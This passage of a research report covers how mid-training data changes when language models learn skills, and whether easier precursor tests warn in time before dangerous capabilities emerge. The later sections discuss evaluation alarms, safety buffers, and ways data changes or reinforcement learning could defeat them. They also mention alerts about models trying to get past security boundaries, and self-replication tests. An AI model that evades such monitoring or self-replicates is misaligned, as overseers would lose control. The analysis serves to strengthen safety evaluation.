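| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 67.5 → 69.5 | 81.3 → 83.8 | 84.2 → 89.7 |
| WinoGrande (whom a pronoun refers to) | 67.8 → 66.5 | 75.8 → 77.2 | 82.4 → 83.0 |

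At every size, mathematics improved most and WinoGrande scores barely changed. If a score of 50 counts as passing, the 7-billion-parameter model had passed five of the ten tests by the end of pretraining. It passed GSM8K, DROP and AGIEval only after mid-training, and it never passed the other two. GSM8K rose from its lowest score of the ten before mid-training to its fifth highest afterwards, ahead of MMLU.

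The smallest model's gains on ARC-Challenge and MMLU probably overstate how much science it learned in this phase. At the end of pretraining, it scored close to the guessing level of 25% on both, but 50 on TriviaQA, which is not multiple-choice. The instruction data may therefore have taught it the multiple-choice format as well as some science.

The same model also improved suddenly at writing how-to procedures, a skill *How2Everything* (2026) tested across OLMo checkpoints. The 1-billion-parameter model's score rose slowly from 0.06 at step 20,000 to 1.59 at the end of pretraining, about 1.9 million steps later, then jumped to 6.39 after mid-training. The average length of its answers barely changed during mid-training, so length doesn't explain the jump. The 7-billion-parameter model had reached 7.10 a fifth of the way through pretraining, so a larger model could gain this skill without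 mid-training.

None of the ten tests in the table covers programming, so they can't show whether removing most of the code made the models worse at it.

### How much comes from the falling rate, and how much from new data?

To separate the two, Walsh and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint from the end of pretraining and lowered the learning rate to zero over 50 billion tokens, using different data each time. In one run, the data came from the original pretraining mixture. The mathematics column uses a sample of 200 GSM8K questions:

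| Data while the rate fell | Multiple-choice tests | Tests with written answers | MMLU | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Original mixture | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Better web pages, code and reference texts | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Better web pages and instructions | 74.2 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
| Better web pages and mathematics | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |
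| Better web pages, mathematics and instructions | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

The falling learning rate alone accounts for 4.4 of the 6.1 points that the last mixture gained on multiple-choice tests, and for 2 of the 3.3 points on MMLU. It accounts for only 1.3 of the 7 points on tests with written answers, and for none of the gain in mathematics, where the score of 27.0 is three questions below the starting point, a difference well within chance. The original-mixture run also trained on 50 billion extra tokens, but after 4 trillion, these probably made little difference.

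The instruction data raised the mathematics score by more than 17 points without any dedicated mathematics source. The model may already have been able to do some of the arithmetic but not set out a solution.

Much smaller amounts of data can also have a large effect. In short trial runs, mixing about 200 million tokens of mathematics with a larger amount of web text raised the score on the 200 questions from 28.5 to 63.5. The whole run was 576 million tokens, or about 140 steps at the model's usual batch size. If checkpoints were saved 1,000 steps apart, the entire rise could happen between two of them, and they wouldn't show how the score changed along the way.

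This mathematics data included GSM8K's training problems and copies of them with different numbers, so the gain on GSM8K may not carry over to other kinds of mathematics.

The form of the data mattered too. One collection of 11 million school problems had answers written in code, and training on a version of it lowered the score slightly, to 25.0. Training on problems and solutions that another model had rewritten in ordinary language raised the score to 65.5. That training run was about twice as long, but this alone is unlikely to explain a 40-point difference.

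No run in these experiments used the new data without lowering the learning rate, so we can't tell whether the mathematics data would have worked just as well at a constant rate. The experiments also don't test the explanation that later steps erase less, though it is plausible.

### Olmo 3 brings reasoning forward

Olmo 3's mid-training also targets mathematics, code and general knowledge, but Ettinger and colleagues added written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. They chose between data mixtures partly by how well the resulting models responded to post-training. A skill usually associated with reinforcement learning may therefore begin to appear during mid-training.

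Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 44 days. Mid-training took only a day and a half, including the time to average and test the models, and extending the maximum input length to 65,000 tokens took about another day.

*ArchSpace* (2026) trained two baseline models, one with the Qwen3.5 design and one with the Olmo 3 design. Mid-training raised their average scores on Olmo 3's main set of tests from 27.9 to 46.3 and from 26.2 to 40.5, respectively. The limit on input length also rose from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens between the two measurements, so the gains may not come only from better skills. The averages also don't show which skills improved.

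There is some evidence that mid-training moves a model towards the one that reinforcement learning later produces. *ReMiT* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that models give to each token of a text. By this measure, a mid-trained model was much closer than the pretrained model to the final, reinforcement-trained one. This is partly inevitable, because reinforcement learning starts from the mid-trained model.

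Their experiment is more informative. They used a reinforcement-trained model to decide how much each token should count in mid-training:

weight = 2 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is the log-probability of the right token under the reinforcement-trained model minus that under the model in training, compared with the average difference for that passage. A token counts as usual if d is 0 and about 1.5 times as much if d is 1, although the method caps the weights to keep training stable. The largest differences were often on words that connect steps in an argument, such as "Therefore" and "So". On a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, this method raised average accuracy on ten tests by 5.2% and reached the level of ordinary mid-training six times faster. Developers can therefore change how quickly a model learns skills without changing the training text.

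### Is it better to introduce specialised data early?

OLMo 2's results show that adding data late in training can work, but not that late is the best time to add it. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) varied the timing. They trained Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens of web text. Partway through, they replaced some of the web text with code, mathematics, instructions, general questions and answers, or better web pages. They then fine-tuned each model on a small dataset and measured its loss on that task and on ordinary web text.

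In the 1-billion-parameter model, code lowered the loss on a Python task from 2.174 to 1.888, so the model gave the right token about a third more probability. Mathematics data lowered the loss on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851. Data that did not match the task usually made little difference, and instruction data hardly helped on any of the four tasks.

The training text contained far more code than instructions, however. Code made up 20% of the text from about a tenth of the way through training, which comes to roughly 23 billion tokens of code. Instructions made up 5% of the last third, or about 2 billion tokens. The small amount of instruction data may partly explain its weak effect.

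Mid-training also affected how much the models forgot during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the loss on web text was 3.018 for the model that had seen mathematics and 3.134 for the one that had seen only web text. But the model that had seen code ended at 3.158, so specialised data protected general knowledge only in some combinations. Liu, Neubig and Xiong give a mathematical reason why it can help:

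increase in web-text loss ≤ −η · Σ (gᵂ · gᵀ) + c · η · (starting loss on the task − lowest possible loss)

Here gᵂ and gᵀ are the gradients for web text and for the task, the sum runs over all the fine-tuning steps, and c is a constant. If the two gradients point in similar directions, fine-tuning causes little forgetting. Mid-training on similar data also lowers the starting loss, so fine-tuning has less to change. The formula gives only an upper limit, and actual forgetting can be much smaller.

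One experiment on the effect of timing varied the share of code and its starting point in the two smallest models used, which had 70 and 160 million parameters. An 80% share gave the best results on the Python task when code came early, but was much worse than a 10% share when code came after 105 billion tokens.

Using a larger share of code did not make up for introducing it later. Results were worse with 20% code starting at 63 billion tokens than with 10% starting at 42 billion, and worse still with 30% starting at 84 billion. The 20% and 30% models did worse even though each would have seen about 13 billion tokens of code by the end of training, compared with about 9 billion for the 10% model.

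Liu, Neubig and Xiong suggest that models become less able to adapt as training goes on. But the learning rate was also falling, so the models that received code late made smaller updates when learning from it. Separating these explanations would require introducing the code late and raising the learning rate again.

A larger experiment also favours introducing data early. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on 1 trillion tokens. One version had no reasoning data in pretraining, while in the other three it made up 20% of the text. They then fine-tuned all four on reasoning problems and trained them further with reinforcement learning. The models with early reasoning data kept their advantage and finished 19% ahead on expert-level tests. More fine-tuning did not let the other model catch up.

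The early group had seen about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data before fine-tuning began, so part of the difference may come from the amount of data rather than its timing. The experiment also compares pretraining with fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the same tokens had come in mid-training.

In the same paper, adding a small set of high-quality solutions to an already varied pretraining mixture made almost no difference at first, but led to a 4% gain after fine-tuning. This makes emergence times harder to interpret, because a test at the end of pretraining would not have shown the gain.

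### A recipe with a trillion tokens of code

Annealing can take up a substantial share of training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, which trained on 20 trillion tokens at a steady learning rate. The developers then lowered the rate to a hundredth of its peak over 5 trillion tokens and kept it there for another 1.6 trillion. These two steps made up about a quarter of all training.

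The collection of text for this phase contained about 1.03 trillion tokens of code, a quarter of OLMo 2's entire pretraining text. But the share of code changed less than this number suggests:

| Type of data | Steady phase | Annealing |
|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 50.3% | 36.4% |
| Code | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| German | 7.2% | 15.3% |
| Reasoning | 10.4% | 11.8% |
| Instructions with answers | 3.5% | 8.5% |
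| Academic texts and encyclopedias | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Mathematics | 6.0% | 5.2% |

During annealing, the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose by 18.3 points, and the score on the science and mathematics part of MMLU rose by 9. The larger share of code can hardly explain the programming gain by itself. The falling learning rate, better code and programming instructions may also have contributed, but Droste and colleagues did not separate their effects. They also tried lowering the learning rate from its final value to zero over another 300 billion tokens, but saw no clear benefit and discarded the result.

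Scores can rise during annealing because the training data contains test questions, so a smooth rise in this phase is not enough to show that a skill has emerged. In one case, developers mistakenly included reworded questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, in the annealing data. The model's score on part of GPQA rose from 32.3 to 43.4, with no sudden jump that might have alerted them. They learned of the mistake only when outsiders examined the published data.

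### An order that developers can choose

We can't use a stable order in early pretraining to predict which skill a model will learn next once developers change the data. The study behind the implicit curriculum hypothesis covered at most the first trillion tokens, and OLMo 2's mid-training began long after that point.

The choice of mid-training data can matter a great deal even when every run starts from the same model. Walsh and colleagues tried six mid-training mixtures on one pretrained 7-billion-parameter checkpoint and averaged the models from three runs of each. The averaged models scored between 43% and 77% on their 200 mathematics questions, but only between 62.0% and 63.7% on MMLU. If 70% were the threshold for having learned school mathematics, three of the six averaged models would meet it. The score of 43% came from a mixture whose best single run scored 60.5%, so averaging models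 can also weaken a skill that one of them had.

Similarly, a developer who filtered hazardous knowledge out of the pretraining text could still introduce it through specialised data in mid-training.

Mid-training doesn't necessarily let developers teach skills in any order. The larger OLMo 2 models were ahead of the smallest in mathematics before mid-training and far ahead after it. A model may need certain component skills from pretraining before specialised data can help it. Mid-training might even preserve the usual order among closely related skills, with a component skill appearing before the skill that builds on it, both within a few hundred steps.

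None of these studies measured that order. They mostly compared broad test scores before and after the phase, or loss after fine-tuning. The experiments on timing used small models. A direct test would start from one pretrained checkpoint and run mid-training with several data mixtures, some rich in a component skill and others rich in the composite skill built from it. Researchers would save checkpoints every few steps and give each one the small tests that Liu, Sun and colleagues used in early pretraining. Repeating the runs with a constant learning rate would show whether annealing changes the order or only the scores.

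## Can an easier skill be relied on to appear before a dangerous one?

Developers can't fully rely on an easier skill appearing before a dangerous one, because a change in the training data can reverse the usual order or make both appear at almost the same time. Precursor tasks, the easier tests meant to warn of a dangerous skill, may therefore fail to give a warning in time. Developers and government institutes already use these tests, although there seems to be no published evidence that dangerous skills follow easier ones within a training run.

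### The reasoning behind a precursor task

Suppose a developer worries that a model in training will become able to break into company networks. Testing this directly takes a lot of work, so the developer regularly checks whether the model can find a flaw in a short program, and keeps training as long as it can't. This policy is safe only if five things are true:

1. A model can't break into networks unless it can find flaws in short programs.
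2. A model that can find such flaws will pass the test.
3. The model passes the test before it can break into networks.
4. The gap between the two is long enough for the developer to run the test and act on the result.
5. The order and the gap seen in earlier models also hold for this one.

If the model passes the test, the developer only has to look more closely, so a false alarm just wastes time and money. It is much worse if the model fails the test when it already has the dangerous skill or is about to learn it, because the developer would then keep training.

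### Who uses early warnings

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to such a level. Because a model could reach the level between two full assessments, the company also sets lower "alert thresholds" that give it time to react. If progress is so fast that the "safety buffer" is too small, the company may test more often or change the thresholds.

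Google DeepMind gives no evidence about the order of skills in describing this process, but it may not always need any. If a score of 60% on some test counts as dangerous and the alert is set at 40% on the same test, a score that rises gradually has to pass 40% first, and the amount of warning depends only on how fast it rises. The order in which two skills appear matters when the alert comes from a different, easier test.

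A chart in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows how well models do on basic precursor skills, described as "skills upstream of hazardous capabilities", and on simplified versions of AI research and self-replication (a model copying itself to other computers). The institute says that people could lose control of AI only if models had certain precursor capabilities, and that tracking these is one of its priorities. But the chart arranges models by release date, so it can't show which skill a model learned first during training.

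Meta tested its Code World Model on biology questions at several levels of expertise. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says the tests don't cover every ability that could help someone in the real world, and judges that releasing the model openly is unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. Scores from a release-ready model don't show whether it learned the easier levels first.

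### Does the dangerous skill need the easier one?

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, defines precursor skills as ones that must appear before a dangerous one. Its *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) describes them as "skills without which a certain action by an AI model would be impossible". In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) propose sorting precursors into zones by how close they are to a dangerous capability. Under their proposal, developers would report each precursor to a government AI safety institute as soon as internal tests found it.

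By this definition, a precursor can't appear after the dangerous skill, though someone still has to work out which skills meet it. People may choose a skill because humans learn it first, but models don't always learn skills in the same order as humans.

The right list of precursors can also change with the training data, so a developer who changes the data may need a new list. Minniti and colleagues call one skill a prerequisite for another only if a network in its current state, with its current data, can't learn the two in the opposite order. In their parity experiments, the same pair of skills could meet this condition with one mixture of data but not with another.

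Tools can remove the need for a precursor. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text knew little about biological threats, but they could use such knowledge when it was in the prompt, for example after a web search. A model could therefore fail a test of what it remembers and still be able to do the dangerous task with a search engine. Google DeepMind says it tries to give models suitable software and extra computing power during evaluations, which should reduce the risk of missing such an ability.

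### When the pass mark is too high

Even if the dangerous skill depends on the easier one, the alarm can come too late because of the pass mark. An attack with several steps is like a long answer under exact match, since one mistake spoils the whole. If the errors are independent, these are the scores on each step at which the whole attack works one time in ten:

| Steps in the attack | Score on each step |
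|---|---|
| 2 | 32% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 20 | 89% |

An attack that works one time in ten can already be dangerous, because someone who tries it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. With a pass mark of 80% on each step, the alarm would come only after attacks with two, five or ten steps had passed that success rate. The developer should therefore set the pass mark for the easier skill by working backwards from the success rate at which the dangerous skill becomes a problem.

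### How often would the alarm have come in time?

The 76 cases in which Liu, Sun and colleagues compared a composite task with its components give a rough answer. They used the same pass mark for both. Suppose that one alarm sounds when the model passes either component, and another only when it has passed both:

| When the composite appeared | Cases | Alarm on either component | Alarm on both components |
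|---|---|---|---|
| After both components, or tied with the later one | 54 | No later than the composite | No later than the composite |
| Before one component | 19 | No later than the composite | Too late |
| Before both components | 3 | Too late | Too late |

An alarm triggered by either component skill would have gone off by the time the composite skill appeared in 73 of 76 cases (96%). An alarm that required both components would have done so in 54 cases (71%). These percentages are rough because it is unclear how the study arrived at 76 cases.

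Some of the 54 may also be cases with nothing to warn about, because models almost never learned the 14 composites that involve spelling a word backwards. If the 76 cases include each of the 38 composites twice, 28 involve backward spelling, and excluding them leaves 48. If all 28 counted as successes, the alarm on either component would have worked in 45 of the remaining 48 cases (94%) and the alarm on both in only 26 (54%).

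In all three cases where the composite skill appeared before both of its components, one component was naming the first letter of a word. People find this easy, but models can learn it late, possibly because they receive tokens rather than letters. A developer who picks precursors by how easy they look could repeatedly choose skills that appear after the dangerous one.

These figures count ties as successes, so the warning time may be zero. Liu, Sun and colleagues used checkpoints between 20 and 50 billion tokens apart, and Ai2 pretrained its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at about 125 billion tokens a day. At that speed, a lead of one checkpoint would last about 4 to 10 hours. A safety review could easily take longer, so a developer would need automatic tests and a rule for pausing the run.

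Some companies can react quickly to other kinds of alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. But those alerts concern what a model does, such as trying to get past a security boundary, not which skills it has just learned.

An alarm can also come too early to be useful. Every model in the study learned to copy text early, so an alarm based on copying would go off near the start of every run and give the developer no information about attacks.

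### Why the order might hold for dangerous skills

Relying on precursors is reasonable when the dangerous skill is long and complicated. The order of skills was fairly stable across model families trained on different text, and most composite skills appeared after their components. Web text probably contains far more short programs with known flaws than complete records of successful attacks. If learning time depends on difficulty divided by frequency, a skill that is both harder and rarer than its components should appear after them. In the parity experiments by Minniti and colleagues, no composite was learned before its component, even when the composite was slightly more common.

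Combining several precursors makes a miss less likely. If each of the 76 composites had two components, 25 of the 152 components (16%) came too late. If one component being late didn't affect the other's chance of being late, both would be late in about two of the 76 cases, close to the three that Liu, Sun and colleagues found. Under the same assumptions, three components would all be late in about 0.4% of cases.

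But the misses may not be independent. A new dataset could teach a model the dangerous skill without most of its precursors, and then several alarms would fail together.

### When new data can defeat the warning

Suppose, with invented numbers, that examples of finding flaws are ten times as common in the training text as complete attacks. The developer then adds material from security exercises, which makes complete attacks 50 times as common as before but adds no separate examples of finding flaws. Complete attacks are now five times as common as their component, finding flaws. At that ratio, models learned most of the parity composites before their components.

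This would reverse the order only if the model hadn't already learned to find flaws. A developer who introduces the material late in training has some protection, because the model will have learned many components from ordinary text by then. But the model may still lack a component if it is rare on the web or if a filter has removed the text that teaches it.

Reinforcement learning could have a similar effect. A model that practises whole tasks and is rewarded only for the final result can find a way to succeed that tests of the component skills don't measure. For example, an agent might get into a network with a stolen password, without finding a flaw in any program.

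Late in training, a component skill and a composite skill could also both appear between two scheduled tests if security data worked as quickly as the mathematics data did in OLMo 2's short trial runs. Even if the component appeared first, nobody would have time to act on it.

### Why order within a run may not carry over to releases

Developers usually focus their safety tests on the model versions they plan to release. Google DeepMind says it manages risk on "various checkpoints or versions" throughout development, but it requires a full capability assessment only before the first external release of a new model. After later post-training runs, it checks whether the model has gained enough new ability to need another assessment.

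A correct order within a run gives no warning if the developer tests only finished models. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Model tested | Finding flaws | Breaking into networks |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 20% | 0% |
| Second release, 40% of the way through training | 60% | 2% |
| Second release, 80% of the way through training | 85% | 30% |
| Second release, finished | 92% | 55% |

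If the pass mark is 50%, the second model learned to find flaws much earlier than it learned to break into networks. Someone who compared only the two finished models would see both skills appear at once.

Skills can also appear in a safe order across releases but not within a single training run. For example, the first release might be able to find security flaws and the second to break into networks, even though the second model learned to break into networks before it learned to find flaws. Releases often differ in size, data and post-training, so the order in which one model learned skills is only weak evidence about the order in the next.

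Smaller trial runs have the same limitation. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it carried out "smaller-scale training and evaluations" to check the models' behaviour and its safeguards. Such runs may work well for that purpose, but they are a less reliable guide to the order in which skills appear, since the smallest and largest OLMo 2 models learned many skills in a different order.

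A safety buffer between releases has to be large enough to cover the progress that models make before anyone reacts:

b > r · (t₁ + t₂)

Here b is the distance between the alert threshold and the dangerous level, r is the fastest rate at which the score is likely to rise, t₁ is the time between tests and t₂ is the time needed to respond. The AI Security Institute reports that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, or about 27 points a year. At that average rate, models would cross a 10-point buffer in a little over four months. Progress is rarely that steady, so a developer would need a larger buffer or more frequent tests.

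For the most dangerous skills, a warning between releases may come too late, so developers need to know what happens within a training run. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a system that reaches "High" capability, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". OpenAI said in August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity before it was released.

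### Have researchers tested dangerous skills at successive checkpoints?

No published study seems to follow dangerous skills in cybersecurity, biology or deception, or harmless stand-ins for them, through the checkpoints of a training run. Developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

O'Brien and colleagues came fairly close to testing this in biology. They chose the length of training so that their models would reach 50% on the public version of WMDP-Bio, their stand-in for hazardous knowledge. But their main results are for finished models, so they don't show whether the models learned to answer easier biology questions before harder ones.

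*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) started from a checkpoint, a nearly finished version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The researchers used reinforcement learning, a web browser and expert data to make the model as capable in biology as they could. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 model on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks tend to leave out, and lower on all the other biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High level.

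This method can show how much further training might bring out of a checkpoint, but with a single starting point it can't show the order in which skills appear. On a set of open-ended biology questions, the model mostly refused to answer at first but later beat the human expert baseline. If a developer counted refusals as wrong answers in a precursor test, it could conclude that a model lacked a skill when the model had only declined to answer.

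### What a developer could do with its own checkpoints

A developer could begin by measuring the order in which a model learns harmless skills that resemble the dangerous one in structure. For cybersecurity, it could pair small tasks, such as finding a planted bug, with longer ones, such as using several bugs to reach a file in a practice network. It would test the model on both at every checkpoint and record how much time passed between the model learning one and learning the other. If both skills first appear at the same checkpoint, the developer should count the pair as a failure, because the easier skill gave no advance warning.

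Testing this on harmless pairs of skills would take many pairs. If n independent pairs show no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 5% therefore takes about 60 pairs, and below 1% about 300. The harmless pairs would also have to be good stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and testing more pairs can't guarantee that.

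The developer could then estimate how often the training examples require each component and each composite. Even a rough comparison of two data mixtures could be useful. If a new dataset makes complete attacks 50 times as common but barely changes the share of examples about finding flaws, the developer should stop relying on the old order. The parity experiments can't give an exact threshold for language, because the ratios at which composites began to overtake their components depend on how hard those particular puzzles are.

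Each change in the training data is a reason to measure the order again. The developer could first train a copy of the latest checkpoint on a small amount of the new data and test it every few steps. The OLMo 2 trial run with mathematics data used about 0.014% as many tokens as the model's pretraining. A trial this small could reveal a dangerous skill before the main run reaches the new data, whether or not an easier skill appears first. But the copy may become dangerous itself, so it needs the same protection as the main model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the responsible approach is now to train frontier models without live access to the internet.

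Outside experts could check some of this work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal resources, which can include model checkpoints and training data. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training runs. The planned assessments focus on alignment, monitoring and safeguards, but the same access would let an assessor test the checkpoints in sequence, measure how long precursor skills appeared before a dangerous one, and publish the result.
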